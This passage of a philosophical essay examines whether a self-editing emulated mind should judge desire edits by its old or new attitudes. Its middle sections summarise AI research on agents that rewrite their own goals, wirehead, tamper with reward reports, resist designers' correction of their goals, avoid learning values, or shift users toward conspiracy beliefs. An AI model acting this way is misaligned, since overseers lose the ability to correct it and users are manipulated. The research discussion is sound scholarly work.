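- His conflicting values make him who he is, so a wholehearted John would in an important sense not be John.

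An editing tool would remove the first of these disadvantages. If John deleted his love of the hunt, he would have no yearning left to feel alienated from. The second and third would become worse, because he could no longer see what he had betrayed. Feldman and Hazlett describe his ambivalence as sensitivity to two real goods, and an edit that made him wholehearted would make him insensitive to one of them. They make a similar point about Sergio, who is half in love with David, who is fun but unwilling to talk seriously about anything. If Sergio became wholehearted, he might stop noticing David's faults.

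Frankfurt grants that it can be reasonable to feel drawn in several directions, but denies that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake. In *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously*, Golden goes further than Feldman and Hazlett and offers a rival ideal he calls humility. A humble person treats her commitments as open to challenge, and accepts conflict and loss as part of how she learns and changes. Golden objects that Frankfurt's ideal makes every inner conflict look like a defect.

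Frankfurt is right that ambivalence causes problems. Someone has to decide who operates on Tuesday, and a surgeon who can't make up her mind doesn't help the patient. But deciding what to do doesn't require deciding which desire to keep. Chen argues that freedom doesn't require wholeheartedness, and that a person can act freely on a desire she endorses despite her reservations. Mara could hand over the rare case, mean it, and still be unsure whether she would be better off without the craving.

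### Four ways to deal with the conflict

If neither the level of an attitude nor the idea of a true self can settle the matter, Mara has to compare what each edit would do. She has four broad options, two of which don't require deleting anything.

She could edit the lower level, as Edit A does. This makes most sense when the craving does harm and gives her no information she couldn't get another way. Her craving seems to harm some patients, and without it she would still know which operations were hard. The danger is that editing a feeling can look just as reasonable when the feeling is right. Bennett discusses the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God justly condemns some people to eternal torment. Edwards wrote that the saints in heaven would feel no pity for the damned, because pity would not be fitting. Bennett notes that this assumes people can adjust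 their pity to suit an authority. An emulated Edwards could actually remove his pity, and then nothing about his doctrine would trouble him.

Mara could edit the higher level, as Edit B does. Someone who feels guilty about a harmless desire may have good reason to do this, and so would Huck if he deleted only his principle about slavery. It is a poor choice for Mara because her patients would keep losing out and she would lose this reason to mind. It is also easy to edit the higher level too broadly. Huck was angry with one part of his conscience but wanted to be rid of all of it.

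She could weaken one side without removing it. If she weakened the craving, she would still feel it and could still notice if it was ever right, but she would also change which edit she is likely to make next. In the example above, suppose she weakened the craving until it was her stronger desire on only 30% of days, and kept the same habits with the tool. The probability that she would later delete it would rise from 81% to about 96% (0.70 / 0.73). A partial edit is therefore a compromise only if she makes no further edits. A policy of giving recognition no weight, of the kind Bratman describes, has the advantage of leaving both desires at their old strength.

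Finally, she could leave the conflict alone and treat it as information. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who entered the First World War an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist because of what he felt when he saw men die. In one poem, Owen judges that men who "made themselves immune" to pity are the losers, even though they suffer less. Bennett doesn't think people should always follow their feelings. He thinks a mother should let the doctor examine her screaming child, and that it was right to fight in the Second World War despite the horrors. But he wants people to keep their sympathies sharp, and to use their sympathies and principles to check each other.

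Keeping a conflict is useful only to someone who is prepared to let either side change her mind. Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, told his generals to retain their human feelings while carrying out the murder of the Jews, and he praised them for managing it. According to Bennett, he suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions himself, which his doctor put down to a divided mind. Himmler treated his revulsion as a burden to bear and never as a reason to stop.

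Waiting can also put other people at risk, such as the patients whose cases Mara keeps while she studies her craving. She could avoid this by asking a colleague to assign the rare cases until she has decided. She would still want them and still wish she didn't, but she could take as long as she liked to find out whether the desire or the wish was mistaken.

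## Judging an edit by the old attitudes or by the new ones

An edit can change the attitudes a mind uses to judge it, so the endorsement check has to specify whose approval counts. Prior endorsement is approval by the mind as it is before the edit, and later endorsement is approval by the mind that results from it. Someone who learns to like olives is much the same judge before and after, so it hardly matters when we ask her, but it matters a great deal for two of Mara's three edits.

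| Edit | Prior endorsement | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| A: deletes the craving for recognition | Yes | Yes |
| B: deletes the wish to be rid of the craving | No | Yes, in that she no longer objects |
| C: strengthens the craving and makes her content with it | No | Yes |

Edit A gives Mara what she wishes for, and afterwards she still has the wish and is glad it was met. Edits B and C would leave her acting on the craving, so she rejects both. After Edit B she would remember wishing the craving were gone, much as she might remember once wanting to be a vet, and she would have no complaint.

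Edit B passes the test of later endorsement only weakly, because Mara would be indifferent to her craving, not pleased with it. A stricter rule that required active approval would reject Edit B but still allow Edit C, although Edit C takes her further from what she originally wanted. An editor who wanted to get a harmful change past this rule would have to change more of her.

### Edits that approve of themselves

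If only later endorsement counts, the endorsement check no longer stops a dealer from editing an unwilling addict to love the drug, because the edited addict would happily approve. Anyone who can install a desire can usually install approval of it too, so later endorsement rules out only edits that leave out the approval.

Edit C is a self-approving edit, meaning that it also installs approval of itself. Its two parts are easier to judge separately. Mara would refuse an edit that only strengthened her craving, and she would regret it afterwards, because she would still have her wish and the craving opposing it would be stronger. Her later approval of Edit C therefore comes entirely from the part that replaces her wish with contentment. To judge a self-approving edit, Mara can set aside the approval it would install and ask whether she would welcome the rest.

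Edit C makes Mara content with the craving, but she could still resent how she got it. Her memories are intact, so she might say that she enjoys wanting recognition but that nobody should have done this to her. A thorough editor would also prevent this resentment and weaken the concern for patients that might otherwise lead her to regret the edit.

An edit isn't bad just because it makes the person approve of it. Mara might make herself more patient with trainees and also make herself enjoy being patient. Part of her later satisfaction would come from the edit, but she wanted the patience beforehand and would have welcomed it even without the enjoyment. The installed approval does no harm in this case, though it isn't evidence that she chose well.

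Later approval can be evidence in favour of an edit if the edit didn't change the attitudes used to judge it. Edit A removes a craving but leaves the attitudes by which Mara assesses her life unchanged. If she found a year later that surgery had become dull and that she missed caring who noticed, she would have learned something she didn't know when she chose. If she was still glad, that would count in the edit's favour. After Edit C, her gladness would be evidence only that the edit had worked. A complaint would be much more informative, because she would be making it despite an edit designed to prevent it.

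Suber draws the same line in terms of consent. He says it would be a "horrible imposition" if he could make you vile and make you like it. You would then consent to the change, but only retroactively. When he argues that consent can make a change of desires acceptable, he means prospective consent, given before the change.

Suber still gives some weight to a person's later attitudes. Suppose a machine has changed itself in a way that it enjoys but its friends regret, and the friends have a copy of its earlier state. Suber thinks restoring the copy against the machine's wishes would be paternalistic, provided the machine is still competent. He compares this to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the Methodist would never have agreed to convert. He allows that fraud or duress might invalidate the new consent. So Mara's contentment after Edit C wouldn't show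 that anyone was right to make the edit, but it might still be a reason not to reverse it against her will.

### Three ways for an agent to value its future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical version of the choice between the old attitudes and the new ones. It models artificial agents that can rewrite their own goals. An agent's goal is a utility function, which assigns a score between 0 and 1 to what has happened so far. At every step, the agent acts on the world and selects its utility function for the next step, which can always be the one it already has. The model lets the agent make any change at any time, which exaggerates what a real machine could do.

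The agent's present utility function is u₁, the one it selects for the next step is u₂, and so on. Everything that has happened by the end of the first, second and third steps is h₁, h₂ and h₃ respectively. The agent multiplies each score by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, each of which chooses whatever it expects to give the highest total.

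- A **hedonistic** agent adds up u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + … Each step gets its score from the goal that the agent will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent adds up u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … Its present goal scores everything. It predicts events as if it would go on choosing the way it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A **realistic** agent also scores everything by its present goal, but it predicts events from the choices its modified self would actually make.

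The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal because if it adopts a function that gives every outcome a score of 1, its total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no plan can beat that. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent would send the command and stop caring how it played. It would then care only about keeping anyone from changing the function back.

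The ignorant agent doesn't expect a self-modification to affect what it does, so it assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification. It has no reason to avoid a disastrous change, so it could make one by accident.

The main theorem is that if the realistic agent starts with a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal by u₁, then each later choice it makes is as good by u₁ as the one the original policy would have made, however the agent has modified itself in the meantime. The proof considers an agent that has acted optimally so far and could adopt a successor that would choose worse by u₁ after some possible next event. The agent gives every possible event a nonzero probability, so adopting this successor would lower its expected total utility, as measured by u₁. It could avoid that loss by keeping its original policy, so it doesn't adopt the successor,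 and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting itself to compute the same actions faster.

A realistic chess player would therefore leave its goal alone, because a version of itself that got the maximum score for every move would win fewer games. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to make it report false wins. In this example u₁ scores the reward the agent receives, not the games, and the agent can inflate that reward without changing its goal.

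### A worked example

Suppose γ is 0.99, so the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the agent keeps its present goal, it will act in ways worth 10 by that goal. It could instead adopt a new goal that gives every future the maximum score of 100. The agent would then have no reason to prefer one action over another, and it would act in ways worth only 2 by its present goal.

| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps the goal | Value it expects if it adopts the new one | What it does |
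|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | Adopts the new goal |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 2 | Keeps the present goal |

The ignorant agent expects 10 from the new goal because it wrongly assumes that it would go on acting as it does now, but it would get only 2.

Mara could reason in any of these ways about Edit C. If she thought only about how satisfied she would be, she would choose as the hedonistic agent does, and by that standard it would be even better to make herself content with everything, including her patients' deaths. If she assumed that Edit C would end her guilt without changing how she shares out patients, she would make the ignorant agent's mistake. That mistake is easy to make because guilt can feel like mere discomfort, but hers may be why she sometimes hands over a rare case. If she foresaw the effect of losing it and applied prior endorsement,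 she would refuse Edit C, as a realistic agent would.

The comparison between prior endorsement and the realistic agent is limited because the model gives an agent a single goal and no higher-order attitudes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara's work in the coming years would be worth 6 by her concern for patients and 4 by her craving for recognition, and that after Edit A it would be worth 8 and 1. If her goal is the sum of the two, Edit A lowers the value from 10 to 9, and a realistic agent would refuse it. If only the concern she endorses counts, Edit A raises the value from 6 to 8, and a realistic agent would make it. So the theorem supports prior endorsement only after someone has decided which of Mara's desires belong in her goal.

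### Why an agent would protect its goals

The realistic agent makes an older argument precise. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system would protect its utility function. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist talked it into wanting to burn them, it would work against its original goal. So, judged by what it wants now, the agent should guard against the change.

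He also lists three exceptions. The first is an odd utility function whose score depends on the contents of its own stored copy, so the agent scores best by altering that copy. The second is a function that takes up so much memory that it is worth deleting the parts the agent never expects to use. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, applies when an agent is in conflict with others. The agent might add a taste for revenge to its goals, even if acting on it would harm the agent, and let its rivals see the change so that they have reason to leave it alone.

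The third exception shows that an agent can have good reason, by its present goals, to give itself a desire it lacks. Suppose Mara's hospital kept pressing her to operate with too few nurses, and she knew that she always gave in. She might give herself a stubborn pleasure in refusing, and tell the managers. Prior endorsement would allow this because, although she has no wish before the edit to be stubborn for its own sake, she can see that her patients would do better if she were. Prior endorsement therefore preserves the standards by which she judges changes to her desires, but she may use those standards to make herself quite different.

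### Agents that choose slightly badly

The theorem about realistic agents requires that the agent always make the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relaxed this condition. They considered an agent whose choices are worth at most a small amount ε less than the best available. Without self-modification, such an agent loses at most ε. With it, the possible loss, measured from the point the agent has reached n steps later, is

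ε / γⁿ, up to the maximum of 1 / (1 − γ).

This is because the agent discounts the future. A loss of size d that comes n steps from now reduces the total the agent expects today by only γⁿ × d, so an agent that overlooks losses of up to ε today may overlook a future loss as large as ε/γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 10. If ε = 0.1, the overlooked loss can reach about 0.29 after ten steps and about 2.4 after thirty. By the forty-fourth step it can reach the full 10, so the agent might be achieving nothing by its original goal.

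Tětek and colleagues found that other imperfections don't grow in this way. They looked at agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong goal, have slightly wrong beliefs or discount the future too steeply. If such an agent's scores are off by at most ε at each step, for example, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. This limit doesn't grow over time, because the agent has no reason to make its goal worse.

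These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every careless agent would do so badly. They also point out that if the agent really cares less about the distant future, nothing has gone wrong by its own standards, since the loss is worth at most ε to it today. The loss matters to someone who cares about later years for their own sake and discounts them only because they are hard to plan for.

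Most people are in that position. Mara doesn't think her patients in ten years matter less than this week's, but they are much less vivid to her. She might approve an edit that made her calmer in theatre but gradually made her careless, because the carelessness was too far off to count for much when she decided. Prior endorsement relies on her own judgement of the edit, so any tendency she has to neglect what is distant will also affect the check.

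### Learning what to value

Judging everything by present values has another drawback, which *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates with an example based on a joke by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent is unsure whether it is right to bake people cakes or to kill them, and gives each answer a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it can ask someone which is right and adopt the answer.

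Suppose the agent judges everything by its current values. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, half the time it hears "cake" and bakes one, which it scores at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The other half of the time it hears "death" and causes three deaths, which it scores at 1.5. Asking scores 1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask.

If the agent scored each outcome by the values it would have after hearing the answer, the cake would be worth 1 and the three deaths 3. Asking would be worth 2 on average, so the agent would ask. Prior endorsement can therefore make an agent refuse to learn, and judging by later values can prevent this.

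The cure is incomplete. If the agent can guess that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth 1 and keeping quiet is worth 1.5, so it keeps quiet. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give something up to make sure of hearing "cake". Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. People do it when they take a moral question to a friend they expect to excuse them. Mara might avoid a retired surgeon who she knows would tell her that fame is worthless, and seek out one who owes his career to it.

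To prevent it, Armstrong requires that nothing the agent can do changes its expectation of which values will turn out to be right. He compares this to the rule that nobody can expect looking at the evidence to make a belief more likely on average. The requirement has to hold given any fact the agent might learn. Otherwise the agent could still gain by not hearing a mixed message such as "the right one is whichever is harder to do".

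Armstrong doubts that anyone yet knows how to build an agent that meets this requirement, so he offers a cruder design. When a signal tells the agent to change its goal from u to v, it replaces u with

v − (the total it expects from v) + (the total it would have expected by keeping u).

The agent expects the same total whether or not the change goes through, so it has no reason to block the signal or to bring it about. The formula covers only the changes that the designers have told the agent to accept, so the designers still have to decide which changes are legitimate. The agent also won't protect what it will care about later, and would sacrifice any of it for a tiny gain now.

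Armstrong's examples suggest that Mara's later self may know better than she does now if her new view comes from asking, reading or watching what happens to patients, and she hasn't rigged the enquiry. With Edit C, she or someone else would have decided the answer beforehand, so she wouldn't be finding out what to value.

### Giving every possible self a vote

Neither the earlier self nor the later one is a reliable judge alone, and consulting both may not solve the problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight rules that an AI assistant might follow when it can change the preferences of the person it serves, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They found that each rule either allowed influence that seems wrong or was too cautious to be much use.

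One rule is to follow the preferences the person starts with. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them constantly if he came to believe them. If Bob doesn't believe them when the assistant starts, an assistant following this rule leaves him alone. If he already does, it keeps him a conspiracy theorist and draws him back if he drifts away. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. Under this rule, the assistant turns him into a poet and keeps encouraging him to write long after he wants to stop.

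Derek approves of the change beforehand and hates it afterwards, and the same could happen to Mara. Suppose she admired surgeons who live only for their work, and edited away her interest in everything else. She might be lonely and bored for years while still dutifully operating. A test of prior endorsement would have allowed the edit, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the person will be able to live with the change.

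Another rule is to judge each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. In Bob's case, the first push towards conspiracy theories scores −100, because he still dislikes them. Each later push scores 100, because he has been converted. After three steps the total is +100, and Carroll and colleagues show that for any period longer than two steps the best policy by this rule is to convert him. Edit C would do equally well under this rule, because Mara would object on the first day and approve on every day after that. A rule that uses only the final preferences is worse, because it ignores her objection.

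Carroll and colleagues propose a rule under which the assistant may follow a plan only if the plan is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. The simplest version for Mara would require approval from both her present self and the self the edit would produce. Edit A passes, but Edit C and the edit that would make her live only for work both fail. Requiring both approvals is better than relying on either one alone.

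The full rule is much stricter, because it also counts objections from selves that Mara might never become. For example, the Mara who has been through Edit C likes her craving and would object to Edit A. Carroll and colleagues concede that doing nothing is sometimes the only policy that passes. The rule might still permit a fair amount for a person whose preferences can change only a little. But an emulation with full access to her own data could come to have almost any attitudes, so for almost any edit, some possible Mara would object.

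Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive standard for what is best when preferences change, even for someone who knows exactly how they would change. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of this. That is some comfort to a friend advising Mara, but it is less useful to someone designing a rule for when an editing tool will run, because the rule has to give an answer when the earlier and later selves disagree.

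### What prior endorsement protects

Prior endorsement rules out Edit C and the dealer's edit, which later endorsement would allow, because it protects whatever standards the mind already has, good or bad. Everitt and colleagues say that safety against self-modification "is of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". They add that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a wrongly specified goal. An agent meant to learn its goal gradually will want to make itself stop learning.

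The same holds for people. Frankfurt's willing addict would refuse a cure, and a test of prior endorsement would support his refusal. The test would also have let Huckleberry Finn delete his sympathy for Jim while protecting the principle that condemned it. If a mind wanted giant cheesecakes and endorsed that desire, the test would protect the desire for as long as the mind lasted.

A natural remedy is to give the mind a preference about how its preferences may change. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express such preferences directly, and they suggest extending it so that a person could score the change from one set of preferences to another. Yudkowsky and Soares say it isn't hard to add these "meta-utilities" to decision theory, although they think people revise their values in a messier way. Mara could adopt a preference that nobody alter her attitudes towards her patients until she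 has spent a month on the wards. This would rule out a hasty Edit C, and it might make her more careful about edits she favours.

But this preference would be stored in the same data as her craving. While she has it, she has reason to protect it, just as Omohundro's agent has reason to protect its love of books. An editor could still remove the preference as part of Edit C, and afterwards she wouldn't miss it.

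Once somebody has made Edit C, prior endorsement favours it, because the contented Mara is now the one who must endorse the next edit. If a colleague offered her Edit A, she would turn it down, so the rule that would have blocked Edit C would now block Edit A.

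## Endorsing attitudes that someone or something installed

Perhaps the contented Mara's approval shouldn't count, because an editor installed it. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether the origin of an attitude can matter in this way. Most of them were asking when people act freely and are morally responsible, which is a slightly different question from whose approval should authorise an edit.

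### Ann and Beth

The best-known case comes from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). McKenna quotes a later version in *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012). Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but she cares about many things more than philosophy. She has thought about these priorities for years and is sure that long days in the office would spoil her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists, without telling either woman, to find out why Ann is so productive. He also secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values as Ann and erase any competing values.

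Beth is surprised to find that she now loves her work and that her friends bore her a little. She supposes that her old life had gone stale without her noticing. When she examines her new values, she finds that they fully support a life of philosophy, and she embraces it wholeheartedly. Mele stipulates that Beth, reflecting critically, would reach the same conclusions as Ann. *Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018) adds that we could suppose Beth's deliberation responds to reasons and fits her new character, so that she meets the other leading conditions that ignore a person's past.

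By Frankfurt's standard, Beth's desire to work is as much her own as Ann's is. Yet Ann seems to run her own life, while the dean seems to have taken over part of Beth's. Since the two women now match in every relevant respect, Mele concludes that the difference must lie in how they came to have their values.

Edit C would do to Mara much what the dean does to Beth, except that Mara would remember it. Unlike Beth, she would therefore have a reason to distrust her contentment. But she would already be content when she decided how much that reason matters.

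### Frankfurt's reply

In 1975 the philosopher Don Locke suggested that a devil or a neurologist could give someone all the attitudes that Frankfurt's theory requires. Frankfurt answered that the causes of a person's identifications have no bearing on whether she acts freely. He repeated this in 2002, in a reply to John Martin Fischer in the collection *Contours of Agency*. If someone acts on a desire and is wholeheartedly behind it, Frankfurt wrote, it doesn't matter how she got that way. His only condition was that her desires and attitudes be fairly well integrated with the rest of her mind, because otherwise they would be intruders. He accepted that a manipulator might give a person a whole new character, and that she would then be responsible for the choices it led her to make.

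Frankfurt argued that nobody controls the circumstances that form them. Upbringing and chance can change people radically and still leave them responsible, and he thought it didn't matter whether natural forces or another person deliberately caused the change. "The fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig," he wrote, unless he is a pig against his will. Anyone who disagrees has to identify something the brainwashers did to Beth that ordinary life doesn't do to everyone.

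McKenna, who takes no final position, defends Frankfurt by explaining why Beth might seem unfree even if she isn't. Ann is responsible for more than Beth, because she chose to work this weekend and also made herself into someone who works all weekend. The dean has also wronged Beth by taking away the character she had made for herself, a point McKenna credits to Nomy Arpaly. That wrong could be a good reason to go easy on Beth even when she deserves blame. McKenna also asks his readers to imagine Beth cunningly cheating them out of money. She can reason about right and wrong and control herself as well as Ann can, so it isn't obvious that resenting her would be out of place.

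This defence is helpful because it separates whether Beth is responsible from whether she can excuse the dean. Even if Frankfurt is right that Beth is responsible for what she now does, her approval wouldn't make the brainwashing acceptable. Similarly, a contented Mara might deserve blame for keeping a rare case and botching it, even though nobody was entitled to make Edit C.

Under Frankfurt's reply, the contented Mara could still veto any repair. To deny her that veto, we need an account on which the way someone came to endorse an attitude affects how much the endorsement counts.

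### People with no past

McKenna's main argument against such accounts uses two imaginary women. A god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old with memories of a life she never lived, including a twelfth birthday on which her father gave her a pony. She has firm values, which she believes she formed over years of effort, and she can act against them. The same god creates Suzie Normal as a fertilised egg, and she grows up in the usual way. At thirty she happens to match Suzie Instant exactly. They face the same choice and make the same decision.

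Suppose people can act freely even if earlier events determine everything they do. Suzie Normal then seems to have chosen freely, and McKenna finds it arbitrary to deny this of Suzie Instant only because the causes that produced her took a moment rather than thirty years. But if being in the right state when she acts is enough for Suzie Instant to act freely, it should be enough for Beth, who can be in exactly the same state.

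Mele resists the last step. In *Moral Responsibility* (2025), he distinguishes requiring that a person have a certain kind of history from requiring that she lack a certain kind. Beth had values of her own, which the brainwashers erased. Suzie Instant never had any others, so a rule against Beth's kind of history doesn't count against her. Mele is agnostic about whether someone like Suzie would be responsible for her first action, and he thinks opponents of Frankfurt don't need to settle it.

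The choice between these demands matters a lot for emulations. Mele describes "minutelings", which technicians create by keeping cloned human bodies unconscious for years, then giving each one a copy of a real person's psychological profile, including apparent memories that match the person's real ones. Each lives for no more than a minute. Mele believes that a minuteling and the original are different people, but he notes that someone might call them the same person in two places.

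The same disagreement could arise over Mara. If she is the surgeon whose brain was copied, she spent years forming and testing her values. If she is a new person, technicians installed every attitude she has, including her wish to be rid of the craving. A rule that people own only the attitudes they formed themselves would then disqualify both the wish and the craving, and the endorsement check would have nothing to rely on until she had lived for a while. Mele's approach avoids this result because the copying didn't replace any attitudes the emulation already had. On his approach, Edit C would be a problem because it removed the attitude Mara would have used to refuse it, not simply because it installed a new one.

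Mele gives a precise condition for the cases he has in mind. A person does not act freely, and is not morally responsible for an action, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, her values kept her from even wanting to do anything of that kind.
2. She was morally responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent and for which she is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
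4. As a result, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or she could do so only by drawing on values that the manipulation gave her and that are nothing like her old ones.

His central example is a woman who worked hard to become exceptionally kind. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and she acts on them the next morning.

Edit C doesn't meet this condition, even if a stranger makes it while Mara is asleep. It fails the first step because she has wanted to keep rare cases for years, and the last because her concern for patients survives the edit and could still lead her to give a case away. Mele doesn't claim that his condition covers every way of losing responsibility. He denies that a naughty little boy whom manipulators make kind overnight deserves credit for his first kind act, although a small child has no long-standing system of values. Mele's reasons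 are that the boy did not consent and that he would have had no chance of doing the deed without the manipulation. Neither the condition nor the second reason fits Mara well, since she might easily have kept the case without the edit. An edit that strengthens an existing motive is therefore harder to object to on historical grounds than brainwashing, so an editor who wanted to avoid objections would strengthen cravings the person already had.

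### Three accounts of an acceptable history

Gerald Dworkin, who developed a theory of autonomy based on higher-order attitudes at about the same time as Frankfurt, required what he called procedural independence. A person's approval of her desires does not count if other people secured it by methods that undermine her ability to reflect critically, such as hypnotic suggestion or coercive persuasion. Teachers and friends also shape what people approve of, so Dworkin had to distinguish influences that damage this ability from those that improve it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it is very difficult to draw this line without relying on the idea of self-government that it is supposed to explain.

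If Dworkin is concerned only with the influence of other people, every edit Mara makes to herself passes, including Edit C made on a vain evening. It seems more sensible to judge an edit by what it does to her ability to reflect. An edit that left her unable to doubt her craving would fail, even if she had written it herself. Edit C leaves that ability intact but changes what she cares about when she reflects.

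Edit C bypasses Mara's reflection in the sense that she doesn't reach her contentment by thinking. Edit A does too, since she wouldn't lose her craving by thinking. Edit A is easier to defend because she thought about it beforehand and decided in its favour.

John Christman proposed a more detailed test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). His theory grew out of Frankfurt's and Dworkin's, and Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers its attention to how people acquire their beliefs and desires a crucial advance over those theories. Mele quotes Christman's first condition in *History and Personal Autonomy*: a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman added that her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and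 that her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

For example, a woman who grew up among musicians may never have noticed how she came to love music. By Christman's test, the love is hers as long as she wouldn't have objected to the process if she had watched it happen. The test also gives the expected result for Beth, who would certainly have resisted if she had known what the dean was doing.

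It is less clear how to apply the test to an edit, because someone has to attend to the change. When a desire grows slowly, the person can notice it half formed and decide whether to encourage it. An edit happens between one moment and the next, so she has no chance to do this. Mara would resist Edit C beforehand, but afterwards she could watch a recording of the whole procedure with pleasure. Christman's further conditions don't settle whether the earlier or the later Mara should judge the change, because the later Mara can reflect for a month, rationally and without deceiving herself, and still find nothing to resist.

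Christman must mean the person in whom the desire is still developing, which for an edit can only be Mara before it takes effect. His test is then close to prior endorsement, except that it requires only a lack of resistance. If someone gave Mara a fondness for early mornings without asking for her approval, the test would count the fondness as hers as long as she wouldn't have minded. It would therefore let outsiders install anything a person was indifferent to. Mara might reasonably object to their doing so even if she didn't mind the result.

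In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza instead hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she owns the mechanism that produced it, meaning the kind of process that led her to act, such as ordinary deliberation. She comes to own it by taking responsibility for it. As Mele describes their view, this requires her to see herself as an agent whose choices affect the world and as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. She must also have based these beliefs appropriately on her evidence. This last requirement makes their theory historical, and someone whose manipulators simply installed the beliefs doesn't meet it.

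Mele doubts that the origin of this self-image matters so much. He imagines Phil, a generous man who has long believed, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons replace this belief with its opposite. The next day Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and now thinks he deserves some credit for it. Mele expects that few readers would deny him the credit just because surgeons gave him the new belief.

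Fischer and Ravizza's conditions seem easy for Mara to meet after Edit C. She remembers the edit, and her colleagues would hold her to account for the cases she kept. Within a few weeks she would have ample evidence that she was a fair target for blame when she acted on her stronger craving. She could then take responsibility for her new way of choosing, whoever had installed it. This is a plausible account of how a person comes to answer for a character she didn't choose. But it would not protect her from edits, because she could come to own almost any change by living with it.

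Fischer and Ravizza also discuss an addict who takes a drug because he knows that resisting is futile. Like Frankfurt, they think he isn't responsible, but they add that this holds only if he isn't responsible for becoming addicted. A self-editor who wrote an irresistible craving into her own data would not have that excuse.

### Installing an attitude in oneself

Suppose Beth had asked for the brainwashing after reading about the procedure and thinking it over for a month. Mele's condition would no longer apply to her, because it covers only manipulation without consent. Her new love of work would resemble the results of any other drastic decision, such as joining a monastery.

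McKenna explains how responsibility can carry over from one time to another. Someone who freely gets drunk, intending to drive home, is responsible for the drive even if by then she can't control what she does. A driver who was forced to drink two bottles of tequila is not responsible, though she may be in exactly the same state. McKenna thinks everyone, including Frankfurt, should accept that responsibility depends on history to this extent.

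By the same reasoning, if Mara knowingly made Edit C, she would be responsible for what it did to her patients. It doesn't follow that her contentment should decide whether to undo the edit. The drunk driver is to blame for her condition, but that doesn't make her a good judge of whether to keep driving. Earlier consent can make a person responsible for an installed attitude without making the attitude a reliable guide.

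Consent also has to cover what the edit actually installs. Suppose Mara tried to make Edit A, got it wrong, and ended up in the state that Edit C would have produced. She would have agreed to the procedure and carried it out herself, and she would be content with the outcome. Suber would usually let a competent later consent stand, but he allows an exception when a machine wants something new only because of "amateur self-surgery" that it performed in pursuit of something else. In that case, he says, we can treat its later consents as the result of mistake or coercion.

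What happened to Mara seems better described as a mistake. Nobody forced her to do anything, but she never chose to be content, and none of her reasons for attempting Edit A support contentment. Calling it a mistake also explains why the error doesn't correct itself. A surgeon who cut the wrong nerve would normally want to repair it, but Mara's slip would have removed her wish to repair it.

Not every unplanned change is a mistake of this kind. Suber imagines a machine that sets out to find the secret of joy and decides that tranquillity is better. He classifies this as learning and thinks it deserves respect. Like Mara after her failed edit, the machine wants something it did not set out to want. The difference is presumably that the machine came to prefer tranquillity by considering it, while Mara's contentment came from an error in the code. If the machine had been rewriting itself during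 the search, it might not know whether its new preference came from reflection or from an error.

Consent can also fail at an earlier stage. If the dean had first made Beth eager for the brainwashing and then asked for her signature, the signature would count for very little. If we keep asking where the attitudes behind a person's consent came from, we eventually reach values that the person did not choose. Mele quotes a later essay in which McKenna says that it is "just dumb luck" what values small children start with, and that this has no bearing on whether they are slightly responsible when they act on them. Mele thinks this is too quick. If manipulators gave a kind little boy the values of a bully overnight, it would seem unfair to blame him the next morning, partly because he had already learned from the results of his behaviour and begun to adjust it. Even so, neither philosopher requires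 that people choose their first values. The search for the origin of a person's consent can stop in childhood, provided nobody has replaced the values that developed from those first ones.

### Mistaking a substituted attitude for one's own

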